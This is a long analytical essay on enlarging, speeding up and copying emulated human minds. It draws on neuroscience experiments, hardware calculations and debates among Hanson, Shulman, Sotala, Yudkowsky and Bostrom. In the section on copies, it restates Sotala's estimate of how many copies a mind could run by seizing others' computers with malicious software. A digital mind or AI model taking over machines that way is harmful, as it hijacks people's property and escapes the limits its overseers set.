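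The gene ARHGAP11B acts on basal progenitors, cells in the developing brain that divide to produce neurons. It makes them multiply, which leaves the cortex with more neurons, mainly in its upper layers. When researchers temporarily gave mouse embryos high levels of the gene, the normally smooth cortex folded in about half the cases. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) found that ferrets with the gene produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers.

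Heide and colleagues (2020) tried the gene in marmosets, a kind of small monkey. They included the DNA that controls the gene in humans, so the fetuses expressed it at roughly natural levels. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the cortex was larger, had folds at an age when a marmoset's is normally smooth, and had extra neurons specifically in the upper layers. A primate cortex can evidently grow this way after a very small genetic change. But the experiment stopped at the fetal stage, so it couldn't show whether the animals would have been more intelligent, or even healthy.

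The only behavioural evidence so far comes from mice. Xing and colleagues (2021) bred mice with natural levels of the gene, and *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that their larger cortex and extra upper-layer neurons lasted into adulthood. The mice also did better on cognitive tests, particularly those of memory flexibility, the ability to update what they had learned when circumstances changed. Because the researchers changed the gene themselves, this is better evidence than any human correlation that a mammal can use extra cortical neurons without a new brain design.

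Even so, the gene may have done more than add neurons, and one of its other effects could have caused the improvement. The gene also acts before birth, so the extra cells take part in normal development and form their own connections, unlike neurons added to an adult emulation.

*Rho GTPase Regulators and Effectors in Autism Spectrum Disorders* lists changes in the number of copies of *ARHGAP11B* in some people with autism, intellectual disability or schizophrenia. In the one large group it describes, eight of 1,257 autistic patients had lost a copy, which cannot show that the extra neurons in a larger cortex do harm. Two of the eight also lacked part of *SHANK2*, a gene already strongly linked to autism.

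### Better learning without more neurons

Other experiments have improved learning by changing how existing neurons work. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning in adult mice*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) transplanted precursors of human glia into the brains of newborn mice. Glia are non-neuronal cells that support neurons and influence their synapses. Many of the transplanted cells matured into astrocytes, a type of glial cell that is much larger and more branched in people than in mice.

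Mice given human glial cells strengthened their synapses more readily as adults and learned faster in several tests, including a maze and a test of memory for where objects had been. Mice given mouse glial cells did not improve, so the benefit came from something particular to the human cells, not the transplant itself. Most emulation estimates count neurons and synapses but leave out glia. If human glia also improve learning in human brains, an emulation without them might be less capable than the person scanned, however many neurons it had.

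In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999), Tang, Shimizu and colleagues changed a single component of the synapse. NMDA receptor channels help synapses strengthen when two signals arrive close together. NR2B, one of their building blocks, keeps the channel open longer and is more common in young animals. Mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain remembered objects longer, formed stronger fear memories, unlearned those memories faster, and found a hidden platform in a water tank more quickly.

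Two years later, *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (Wei and colleagues, 2001) reported a drawback. The mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to lasting pain from inflammation. Some of the forebrain areas with extra NR2B process pain, and the extra NR2B seems to have strengthened responses there too. Tang and colleagues would not have seen this because they had tested learning.

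An emulation's engineers could try the same kind of change much more precisely. They could adjust the receptors in memory regions only, run the mind for a while, and restore a saved copy if something went wrong, though they would still have to know what to look for. A simple spiking model has no NMDA receptors to adjust, so this change would require a more detailed emulation.

### Larger brains and disorder

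Some larger brains come with serious problems. *PTEN* is a gene that restrains cell growth, and people with one faulty copy often have macrocephaly (an unusually large head). Some also have autism or intellectual disability.

In *Pten regulates neuronal arborization and social interaction in mice*, Kwon, Luikart and colleagues (2006) deleted the *Pten* gene from some neurons in the mouse cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory. These neurons grew larger, with more and thicker branches, and the brains grew larger too. The mice interacted less with others, overreacted to sensory stimuli and sometimes had seizures. But the neurons had already formed when they lost the gene, so the brains were larger mainly because the cells were bigger. The study is good evidence that disturbing the growth of neurons can damage a brain, but it provides little evidence about the effects of adding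 normal neurons.

Autism is a closer comparison, because at least some autistic children seem to have more neurons. In *Neuron number and size in prefrontal cortex of children with autism*, Courchesne, Mouton and colleagues (2011) examined the brains of seven autistic boys and six boys without autism after death. The autistic boys had 67% more neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and social behaviour. In *Early brain development in infants at high risk for autism spectrum disorder*, Hazlett, Gu and colleagues (2017) scanned infants with autistic older siblings. In the 15 who were later diagnosed with autism, the cortical surface expanded unusually fast between 6 and 12 months, before the whole brain grew too large.

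The excess neurons may not have caused the difficulties that came with them. A single disturbance before birth could both produce too many neurons and connect them badly. Thirteen brains are also a very small sample, and most autistic people do not have unusually large brains. About 2% of the population has macrocephaly by the usual definition, and many of them have large-headed parents and no disorder.

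The autism results count against the idea that extra neurons alone are enough. The boys who had two thirds more neurons than usual in the prefrontal cortex, more than halfway to a doubling, did not become geniuses. Engineers would need to know whether the extra neurons would have helped if they had been well connected, and no human study has tested this.

### How easily changes disturb the brain

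The animal experiments partly support Yudkowsky's worry that a change to one part of the brain could disrupt the rest. Extra NR2B improved memory but made lasting pain worse, and deleting *PTEN* caused clear harm. However, *ARHGAP11B* and human glia improved learning, and researchers have not yet reported comparable harm. Mouse brains therefore tolerate some changes to their number of neurons, their glia and their receptors, though researchers may have missed harm to abilities they didn't test.

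An evolutionary argument also gives reason to expect hidden drawbacks. The essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls it Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change probably did not help people survive and reproduce. A change that raises intelligence should therefore either have some drawback or be one that evolution could not have made.

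The essay also lists exceptions, such as costs that mattered to our ancestors but barely matter now, like the extra food a larger brain needs. People may also accept drawbacks that evolution would select against, such as having fewer children. Algernon's law is therefore a good reason to expect side effects from a change like extra NR2B, which evolution could easily have made. It is a weaker objection to adding neurons, because food needs and difficult births could explain why our brains did not evolve to be larger.

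The essay discusses transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown neurons into a person's brain, but suggests that communication between distant brain regions may limit problem-solving more than neuron count does. Nave's finding that grey matter predicts scores better than white matter is weak evidence against this, because white matter volume is only a rough guide to how well distant regions communicate.

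The essay guesses that editing genes in the adult brain could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, partly because the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. It calculates that choosing enough favourable variants before birth could add 50 IQ points. This assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far beyond any combination yet seen in a person, so the calculation has the same weakness as applying the brain-size formula to a doubled cortex.

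An emulation begins as a scan of an adult, so the lower figure is more relevant. Engineers could get around some of the causes of that lower figure. They could change every simulated cell, whereas gene editing reaches only some living cells, and they might be able to restore childlike plasticity. But plasticity strong enough to absorb many new neurons might also overwrite what the person already knows. None of the mice in these experiments had a lifetime of memories at risk.

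## Calculations for a human mind run in software

Suppose engineers have a working emulation of one person, made of simple spiking neurons that can learn. They could run it faster, copy it, rewrite parts of it to use less computing, or give it more neurons. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists most of these among the advantages a mind in software might have over a person. The list also covers designed AI, which may be easier to modify, so it doesn't separate out the advantages that would require redesigning a human brain.

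| Advantage on Sotala's list | Example | Would a brain need redesigning? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster processing | Two seconds of thought in every second | No |
| More parallel processing and memory | Following more trains of thought at once | It would need more neurons |
| Better algorithms | Replacing a slow procedure with a quick one | Depends on the procedure |
| New mental modules | A sense for computer code, like sight for objects | Yes |
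| Adjustable motivation | Removing boredom and fatigue | Slightly |
| Copying | Many trained workers from one | No |
| Close cooperation | Copies that share one set of goals | No |
| Better communication | Exchanging thoughts directly | Probably |
| Transfer of skills | Passing on a skill as a separate module | Yes |
| Fewer biases | Editing a misleading rule of thumb | Yes |

Extra processors alone would let an emulation think faster but not follow more trains of thought at once, because it would still have the same neurons.

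### How fast a mind could run

Spikes take time to travel through a living brain, and an emulation that runs s times faster than life has to deliver them s times sooner. If a connection has a delay d in the brain, and two machines need a time L to pass a message, the emulation can keep up only if

s ≤ d / L

Feng and colleagues measured L at 1.07 microseconds for one hop between nodes of LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim. Taking 10 milliseconds, or 10,000 microseconds, as a round figure for the delay between distant brain areas gives

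s ≤ 10,000 / 1.07 ≈ 9,300

A delay of 1 millisecond allows a speed-up of only about 930 times. But delays that short mostly occur between neighbouring neurons, which engineers can put on the same chip, where messages arrive much sooner. The 25 milliseconds that Ringo and colleagues calculated for a crossing between the temporal lobes would allow a speed-up of about 23,000 times.

Real networks would do somewhat worse, because many messages need more than one hop. CerebroSim communicated fastest when its nodes formed a virtual three-dimensional grid, in which a message may take three hops. At three hops, the limit for a 10-millisecond delay falls to about 3,100 times faster than life. The limit is only 93 times if the software makes every node wait for a message from the others after each 0.1-millisecond step of brain time.

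Better networks could raise these limits until the speed of light becomes the constraint. At a million times human speed, a 10-millisecond delay becomes 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3 metres. The computers simulating distant areas of the brain would therefore have to be within 3 metres of each other, or about 2 metres if the signals went through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower.

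Heat makes an emulation running a million times faster than real time very hard to build. The least demanding emulation needs about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s in real time, so a million-fold speed-up needs 1.3 × 10^21. Even at perfect utilisation, that would take about 1.4 million H100s. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they could draw nearly a gigawatt in a space the size of a room. A mind that fast would need hardware that uses far less energy per operation. Hanson expects ems, his word for emulated people, to run on reversible hardware, which recovers most of the energy it uses. Nobody builds large computers that way yet.

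Well below these speeds, the network would run short of bandwidth. Each of CerebroSim's nodes simulates about 4.7 million neurons, with an average of roughly 1,200 synapses each. Suppose that every neuron fires once a second, that each spike has to reach 500 other nodes, and that a message uses 5 bytes to identify the neuron. For each second of brain time, one node then has to send

4.7 × 10^6 × 500 × 5 bytes ≈ 12 gigabytes

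LineShine's nodes can exchange up to 381 gigabytes per second, about 190 in each direction, so running the emulation at 16 times real time would fill the links. Putting connected neurons on the same node or adding more links would allow a higher speed.

Memory bandwidth is less of a constraint, at least in theory. Each LineShine processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, so it can read all of that memory about 125 times a second. An event-driven emulation needs to read each synapse about once per second of brain time, so it could run about 125 times as fast as a biological brain. In practice, scattered reads would waste much of that bandwidth.

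No simulation with the same number of neurons as the human brain has reached even human speed. The Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time, so it would have to run 65,000 times faster to reach the thousand-fold speed that Hanson considers typical for an em.

Hanson also expects the hardware cost of an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times faster. This is doubtful for slow ems on machines like today's. An em has to store 800 terabytes of synapse data however slowly it runs, so halving its speed saves little unless it moves to cheaper storage or takes turns with other ems on the same processors. Running faster may cost little extra until memory or the network is saturated, after which costs would rise at least in proportion to speed.

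### What speed adds to ability

Sotala points out that even a 10% speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking each year, and that a large advantage matters most when decisions are urgent. At a thousand times human speed, a mind could do ten years of thinking in less than four days.

But a project rarely consists of thought alone. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show why extra processors may not speed up a program much, and the same formula works for a fast researcher. If a fraction f of a project is thinking, and the thinking becomes n times faster, the whole project speeds up by

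1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

A researcher who spends 90% of the time thinking and 10% waiting for experiments would finish 9.9 times as fast with a thousand-fold faster mind. A million-fold faster mind would barely improve on that, because the experiments would still take as long. The same limit applies to a "speed explosion", in which fast minds design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation even sooner. Sotala notes that this could continue only until it met a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the machines.

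Fast minds would also have trouble dealing with anyone far away. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second, so a mind running a thousand times faster would react in a tenth of a millisecond. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so *The Age of Em* limits virtual reality meetings between minds at this speed to those within 15 kilometres of each other. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres.

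Whether speed can make up for limited ability is harder to calculate. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can multiply numbers too long to hold in mind, so time partly replaces working memory. A slow thinker given a thousand years might solve many problems that a cleverer person solves in one year. But noticing which idea to pursue may depend on holding several things in mind at once, and more time might not help with that.

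### Copies

Once one em has trained for a job, copying it produces another worker with the same skills. If 20 years of training serve a million copies, that is about ten minutes of training per copy. A child takes nearly two decades or more to become productive, and Sotala cites estimates of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising one in the United States.

In Hanson's model of an economy of emulations, employers keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, so wages fall. He expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation, once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. The economy would double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as fast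 as they make other equipment.

In this economy, most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire when it finishes. Many do a single task that takes an hour of their subjective time. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns on the job is lost to the workforce when it ends or retires.

Hanson's 2016 forecast assumes that designed AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which looks much less likely after ten years of progress in language models. If Beam or its successors can do a job with several hundred times less arithmetic than the least demanding emulation, employers have little reason to copy an em for it. Many copies of an em could still share one worker's training, but designed AI has the same advantage.

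Hardware limits how many copies can run. Sotala estimated how many copies a mind could run on other people's computers if it took them over with malicious software. He assumed that each copy needs 10^13 FLOP/s and that the mind could control as many machines as the largest networks of hacked computers known at the time, each a hundred times more powerful than a 2012 personal computer. That gave 12,000 copies. If each copy needs 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the same machines could run about 90. Copies split between homes would probably run slower than real time, because messages over the internet often take longer than 10 milliseconds.

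### Groups of copies that share goals

Copies could also work together more closely than people do. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. Such a group could save its members' states regularly and start every short task from the state saved when a worker was at their best. This would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies, but Shulman thinks it might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, since people lose so much time to fatigue, boredom and sleep.

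He sees a larger gain in experiments. A group could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, test the results, and build the next generation from the best. It could also change the emulation software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic differences. He expects most such changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Experimenting would be the most practical way to improve an emulation for engineers who don't understand the brain well enough to predict what a change will do, though it could be ethically terrible.

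The other benefit is trust, because copies start with the same loyalties, which the group can test thoroughly before relying on them. Since experience may change a copy's values, each would work for a limited time before a fresh copy of the original replaced it. Shulman suggests that rival countries could police a treaty with joint teams of copies, returning the inspectors to a saved state so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

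Hanson is unconvinced, and in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that the parts of a single brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and the members of a firm more closely than those of a nation. This suggests that agreement gets harder to maintain as groups grow. Sharing values also doesn't guarantee that a group will act together well. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains, since copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them.

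His other objection is that copies doing different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved copy therefore has to choose a generalist, who will be worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's method keeps loyalties stable by discarding experience, so it suits short, well-understood tasks better than long research.

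Sharing a mind has a statistical cost too. If each copy's estimate of some quantity has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the answers of a million copies reduces the error by only 11% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and by 55% if the correlation is 0.2. Nobody knows the correlation for copies of one person, but it would probably start high and fall as they gained different experience. Hanson expects successful teams of emulations to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, which would require copies of several people.

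Large groups also need someone to divide up the work. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs, too many for everyone to keep in touch with everyone else. Sotala compares groups of digital minds with companies and universities, which gain parallel thinking power by adding people but lose efficiency as they grow. A million copies of a good engineer might resemble a very large, unusually loyal engineering firm. It could finish projects that no individual could, but each copy would still struggle with the ideas that the original engineer found difficult.

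### Minds that grow old without ageing

Fast ems would quickly reach ages that no person has reached. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, lose flexibility as they accumulate experience. *The Age of Em* describes ems retiring within a few centuries of their own time because younger ems outcompete them. In an interview with Klein, an editor at MIT, Hanson put this at perhaps one century.

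A century of experience takes 36.5 days at a thousand times human speed, about four days at the 9,300-fold limit, and 53 minutes at a million-fold speed-up. If Hanson is right, a problem that needs 500 years of continuous thought has to pass through several minds, each leaving notes for the next. Engineers could restart a younger copy at any time, but it would have to learn the older copy's discoveries from those notes.

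The evidence for this kind of ageing is thin. Old people are often less flexible than young ones, but their brains have also lost cells and accumulated damage, which a spiking model would leave out. A reader commenting on *Can you think of exceptions?* raised this objection to the idea that experience causes the inflexibility. Another replied that scientists often support a theory until they die, even after the evidence for it has failed, which is hard to attribute to biology. But scientists also have reputations to protect, so their loyalty to old theories may have little to do with how brains age.

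An emulated mouse could provide a better test. Researchers could run one for 20 subjective years, about ten times a mouse's usual lifespan, with no cell damage in the model, and check at intervals how well it learned a new maze. A thousand-fold speed-up would shorten the experiment to about a week. If the mouse became steadily worse at learning, the cause would have to be the model's learning rules or the mouse's accumulated experience.

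### A cheaper version of the same mind

Engineers could also reduce the computing an emulation needs by replacing parts of it with code that gives the same outputs. They would record all the inputs and outputs of one part, write or train a program that reproduces the outputs, run it alongside the original to look for differences, and then switch to the program.

How much this saves depends on how much of the brain they replace. If the new code needed no computing at all and covered a fraction f of the original computation, the total would shrink by a factor of

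1 / (1 − f)

The cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. If each neuron needs the same amount of arithmetic, replacing the cerebellum with a perfect substitute that needs almost no arithmetic would cut the total for the brain's neurons by a factor of five. Cutting it by a factor of 100 would mean replacing 99% of the neurons, including nearly all of the cortex.

The best candidates for replacement are parts of the brain that work much the same way in everyone, which may include the early stages of vision. One program could then serve many emulations, and engineers could process their inputs in batches, as they do with language models. Parts that store a person's memories don't allow this saving because they differ from person to person.

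Errors would also add up. Suppose engineers replace 1,000 parts and each replacement has a 0.1% chance of noticeably changing the person. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one change is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Testing could catch many of these changes, but only in situations the engineers thought to test.

Replacing larger parts of an emulation saves more computing, because the replacement program can use any algorithm that gives the right outputs. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. An emulated region can benefit from faster hardware, but it can gain from better algorithms only if someone replaces the one it emulates.

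A region rewritten in this way is only a simulation of the original. The mind's overall organisation may survive at first, because the parts still exchange the same signals, but those signals disappear as engineers merge neighbouring parts to save more computing. If they replace the whole cortex, they will have a designed AI trained to behave like a particular person. It might need far less computing, but most of the reasons for starting with a brain would no longer apply.

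### Choosing where new neurons go

The remaining way to scale an emulation is to enlarge it. The cortex is probably a better place to start than the cerebellum, since elephants have 250 billion neurons in the cerebellum but don't appear to be smarter than humans. Within the cortex, the upper layers are a reasonable first guess, because the gene *ARHGAP11B* added neurons there in mice that did better on cognitive tests.

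Engineers would also have to choose which kinds of neurons to add. Most cortical neurons excite the cells they connect to, but a minority inhibit them, and a network with too little inhibition can develop runaway activity like a seizure. The safest choice is probably to copy the existing mixture in each patch of cortex.

### Wiring them in

The number of synapses grows in proportion to the number of neurons if each neuron keeps the usual number of contacts, but with the square of the number of neurons if each pair of neurons keeps the usual chance of making contact.

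| Cortical neurons | Synapses with 7,000 contacts per neuron | Synapses with a fixed contact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion (human) | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| 32 billion | 2.2 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 |
| 160 billion | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^16 |

At 8 bytes per synapse, a cortex ten times larger would need about 9,000 terabytes if the number of contacts per neuron stayed the same, or about 90,000 terabytes if the probability of contact between neurons stayed the same.

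Fewer direct contacts need not mean much longer routes. In a randomly wired network of N neurons with k contacts each, the average number of steps between two of them is roughly

ln N / ln k

If neurons were wired at random with 7,000 contacts each, a route between two of them would take about 2.7 steps in a cortex of 16 billion neurons and 2.9 in one of 160 billion. The difference is small because each extra step multiplies the number of neurons within reach by 7,000. Routes in a real cortex are longer because most connections are local. A route also doesn't guarantee influence, since a neuron with 7,000 inputs may hardly respond to any one of them. Still, the calculation suggests that a larger cortex wouldn't need vastly more wiring per neuron to stay connected.

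The formulas leave out a problem with adding neurons to a finished brain. All 7,000 of a neuron's contacts in the scanned brain are with existing cells, but in a randomly wired cortex that had always been twice as large, half would be with cells that the scanned brain doesn't contain. To match that wiring, engineers would have to either cut half of the old connections, probably destroying memories, or add new connections on top.

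### Keeping activity in balance

New connections change how strongly each neuron is driven. Suppose a neuron has K independent excitatory inputs, each of strength w, that fire at the same average rate. The mean drive is proportional to K × w, and the random fluctuations around it are proportional to √K × w. Doubling the number of inputs without changing their strength doubles the mean but multiplies the fluctuations by only √2, or about 1.41.

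| Strength of each input after doubling their number | Mean drive | Fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 1.41 |
| Divided by 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Halved | 1 | 0.71 |

No single adjustment to the connection strengths restores both the mean drive and the size of the fluctuations. Cortical neurons often seem to fire when a fluctuation carries them over the threshold, so a change in either could alter how often and when they fire. Engineers could divide the strengths by 1.41 and cancel the excess mean drive with more inhibition, but they would have to do this accurately for billions of cells.

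The right correction also depends on how correlated the inputs are. If every pair among 7,000 inputs has a correlation of just 0.01, doubling the number of inputs nearly doubles the fluctuations. The engineers would therefore have to measure correlations in the running emulation, and the new neurons would then change those correlations.

Adding connections gradually would make errors easier to correct. If the new neurons gave each old neuron 700 extra inputs, its mean drive would rise by 10% and the fluctuations in that drive by about 5%. The engineers could start the new connections at zero strength, so the person would notice nothing, then raise the strengths slowly while watching for problems.

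Another method initially avoids the balancing problem. Engineers could give every cortical neuron a twin. Where one neuron used to drive another, each member of the first pair would now drive a different member of the second. Both twins would receive exactly the input the original did, so they would fire together, and the enlarged brain would behave as before with twice the neurons and twice the synapses. AI developers have enlarged trained networks by similar duplication. However, the mind gains nothing until the twins begin to differ. Their spikes will then no longer coincide, and any memory or skill that depends on exact timing may suffer.

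### Rules from wider artificial networks

Designed AI offers a partial guide to the balancing problem. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to rescale an artificial network as its layers widen, so that settings tuned on a small network also work on a large one. The starting strengths of connections inside the network shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. With a common training method, the size of each learning step shrinks in inverse proportion to the width itself.

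The two rules differ for the same reason that mean drive and fluctuations do. Random starting strengths partly cancel one another, so their combined effect grows only as the square root of their number. Changes made by learning tend to push in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to their number. For a network twice as wide, developers would divide the starting strengths by 1.41 and halve the learning steps.

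An enlarged emulation might need a similar adjustment to its plasticity. If a neuron has twice as many inputs and each synapse still changes by the usual amount after an experience, the neuron's response could shift by up to twice as much, and new memories might overwrite old ones. Halving the change at each synapse would be a sensible first guess.

The analogy is limited, though. Developers usually apply these rules before training, when a network has no memories to protect. The units in artificial networks don't have to be purely excitatory or inhibitory, and they rarely produce spikes. Training adjusts every connection to reduce one overall error, while changes to a synapse in the brain seem to depend mostly on local signals. Later work has extended the approach to deeper networks, but only to networks that people designed and can retrain from the beginning. These results make it more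 plausible that simple rules could keep an enlarged brain stable, but they don't show what those rules would be.

### Training the new neurons

Even if the new neurons are stable, they would be useful only if they learned something the old ones hadn't and the old ones learned to use it. One approach would be to keep the old synapses nearly fixed at first while the new ones change freely, and then let the whole cortex adjust slowly. The new neurons may go unused if the old synapses stay too rigid, but the person may forget things they knew if those synapses change too easily.

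An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would gain twenty years of experience in about a week, but the outside world would seem a thousand times slower to it. It could learn from books, virtual worlds and other fast minds. Learning physical skills and talking with ordinary people would still take the usual time.

Choosing a good design would probably take many trials. If engineers could enlarge or leave alone each of ten brain regions, they would have 1,024 combinations to consider before deciding any details of the wiring. Shulman's experiments on copies would suit this search. A large AI company could run 1,000 copies of the least demanding emulation for one subjective year, which would take about 13 times as much computing as Beam's main training stage. But each trial would be an experiment on a person, who might be badly damaged by it.

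### Physical limits and missing knowledge

The speed of light and the heat from computing are physical limits mainly on how fast a mind can run. They would probably prevent a mind on today's kind of hardware from running a million times faster than a person, but they are little obstacle to one running a hundred times faster. That mind would need much better networks and memory, which engineers know how to improve. The number of copies depends on how many machines people can build and power.

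The calculations give no maximum size for a human-type cortex. If the number of contacts per neuron is fixed, the memory required grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and routes between neurons hardly lengthen. The difficulties are choosing connections, keeping activity balanced and training the added neurons without erasing the person, and nobody yet knows how to do any of these in a brain.

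Researchers could begin by enlarging the cortex of an emulated mouse by a tenth, then by half, and then to double its original size. After each step, they could test how well the mouse remembered what it had already learned and how well it learned something new. If performance stopped improving, they could change the wiring or the learning rules and try again. Repeated failure would suggest that the mouse's design had reached its useful size, though it could also mean that the researchers had not found the right way to enlarge it.

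## Arguments over whether an uplifted mind must become non-human in structure

Engineers could speed up, copy or enlarge a human mind without changing its basic design. Yudkowsky doubts such changes would take a mind very far, and thinks a mind well above human ability would need a different architecture. Whether he is right depends on what the mind has to achieve.

An argument that an uplifted mind must become non-human to meet one standard may not apply to another. The standard could be outperforming every living person at intellectual work, getting as much done with each unit of computing as designed AI does, or surviving competition with designed AI for jobs and hardware. A mind could outperform every human while using hundreds of times as much computing as a designed system, and it could continue to exist for as long as someone paid for its machines.

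### Where "non-human" might begin

Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* defines becoming posthuman as exceeding human limits such as disease, ageing and inevitable death. An em running at a thousand times human speed might meet that definition even though its brain has the same parts as anyone's and learns the same way, so a claim about structure needs a different test. One reasonable test is to count a mind as human in structure, however fast or capable it is, if its organisation falls within the range that human brains develop on their own. That range includes the brains of people born blind and people with unusual genetic conditions.

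| Change | Example | Is the structure still human? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned parameters | More of a receptor that everyone has | Yes, if the new level is close to the normal range |
| Attached tools | A calculator that the mind reads like a screen | Yes |
| More of the same parts | A cortex with twice the neurons | Probably |
| New memory system | A working memory with 400 places | Partly |
| New learning rule | One overall error that adjusts every synapse | No |
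| New motives | No wish for company or rest | Possibly, but the values are not |

A tool stays outside the mind as long as the person reads its results as they would read a screen, because nothing else in the brain has to change. A new memory system requires more change, because other brain regions have to work with it directly. Changing the learning rule alters the mind most, since every later memory and skill depends on it. Motives are separate from structure. A mind could keep a human structure and want things that no human has wanted, or gain a new memory system and still love the same people.

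### Parts that depend on one another

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others, so it works properly only if they behave roughly as they did while it was evolving. In his account, thousands of generations of selection have made the brain robust, but only against conditions our ancestors met.

His main example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome usually have great difficulty with arithmetic and shapes, but talk fluently and are extremely friendly, even to strangers. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist, noted that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while the frontal part is about normal size. He suggested that frontal signals, including social ones, therefore have too much influence. Yudkowsky infers that enlarging a healthy person's frontal cortex could also upset the balance.

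The example is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. The missing stretch contains more than two dozen genes, and losing them could affect sociability directly. People who struggle with most other tasks may also get more practice at conversation. Because the syndrome involves a smaller brain, it is only indirect evidence about enlarging one.

Yudkowsky also points out that drugs, lack of sleep or a slight chemical imbalance can cause psychosis, which suggests that the brain tolerates only small changes. But healthy brains vary a good deal in size, and some changes in the animal experiments improved learning without any reported harm.

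Even if one upgrade works, Yudkowsky doubts that a fifth or sixth would, because each takes the brain further from the conditions it evolved in. The odds fall quickly even if the risk stays the same at every step. If each upgrade has an independent 5% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that 50 in a row are all harmless is

0.95^50 ≈ 8%

Saved copies improve the odds, because engineers can undo any change they recognise as harmful. If their tests catch nine out of ten harmful changes, only about 0.5% of the upgrades they keep will be harmful, and the chance that all 50 are harmless rises to about 77%. But short tests could miss harm that develops slowly. Yudkowsky warns that some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, and that people might not notice their own goals shifting gradually.

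Hanson replied that speeding up every part of the brain in the same proportion should work, and that adding neurons in proportion everywhere was also a good bet. Evolution was limited in how fast it could make neurons run and how many it could fit in, so its never having made these changes is little evidence that they would fail.

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about how hard it is to change a brain safely, which is as much a reason to keep the human architecture as to replace it. Unless speed, copies and extra neurons also stop helping, the argument does not show that a mind needs a new architecture to exceed every human. Yudkowsky himself thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could find a way to upgrade a brain gradually, adjusting everything that depends on each part it upgrades.

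### Why evolution has not already made the improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned reasoning like Algernon's law into what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, a test for individual changes. Anyone who proposes an enhancement has to explain why people have not already evolved to be that way. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of answer.

Some limits on our ancestors' brains, such as scarce food and the width of the birth canal, would not apply to software. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, add that better abstract reasoning might be worth having today even if it left less of the cortex for smell or navigation. An emulation working in a virtual office would need smell and navigation even less.

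People may also want something from their brains other than reproductive success. Greater mathematical ability, for example, could make someone's life better without helping them raise more children. Bostrom and Sandberg consider this answer incomplete until someone can plausibly explain how the change would have reduced reproductive success. If nobody can, the change probably has an important effect that nobody has understood.

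Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. It can't grow silicon chips, and it can get stuck when every small step makes things worse, even if a larger change would help. Losing the appendix might have helped our ancestors, for example, but people with a smaller appendix are more likely to get appendicitis. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

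An upgrade does not pass the challenge just because it is digital. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that the test is whether evolution could have produced the same effect by any method, not just the one the engineers plan to use. Evolution could not have built a digital working memory, but it might have built a larger one out of neurons, so an engineer who wants to install the digital version still has to explain why evolution didn't enlarge the neural one.

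The challenge favours neither human nor non-human designs. Extra neurons do fairly well, as they do under Algernon's law, but strange components that no brain could grow might too. The challenge helps engineers choose between upgrades but gives no reason to think a mind must become non-human to meet any of the three standards.

### Hanson's case that emulations would stay human

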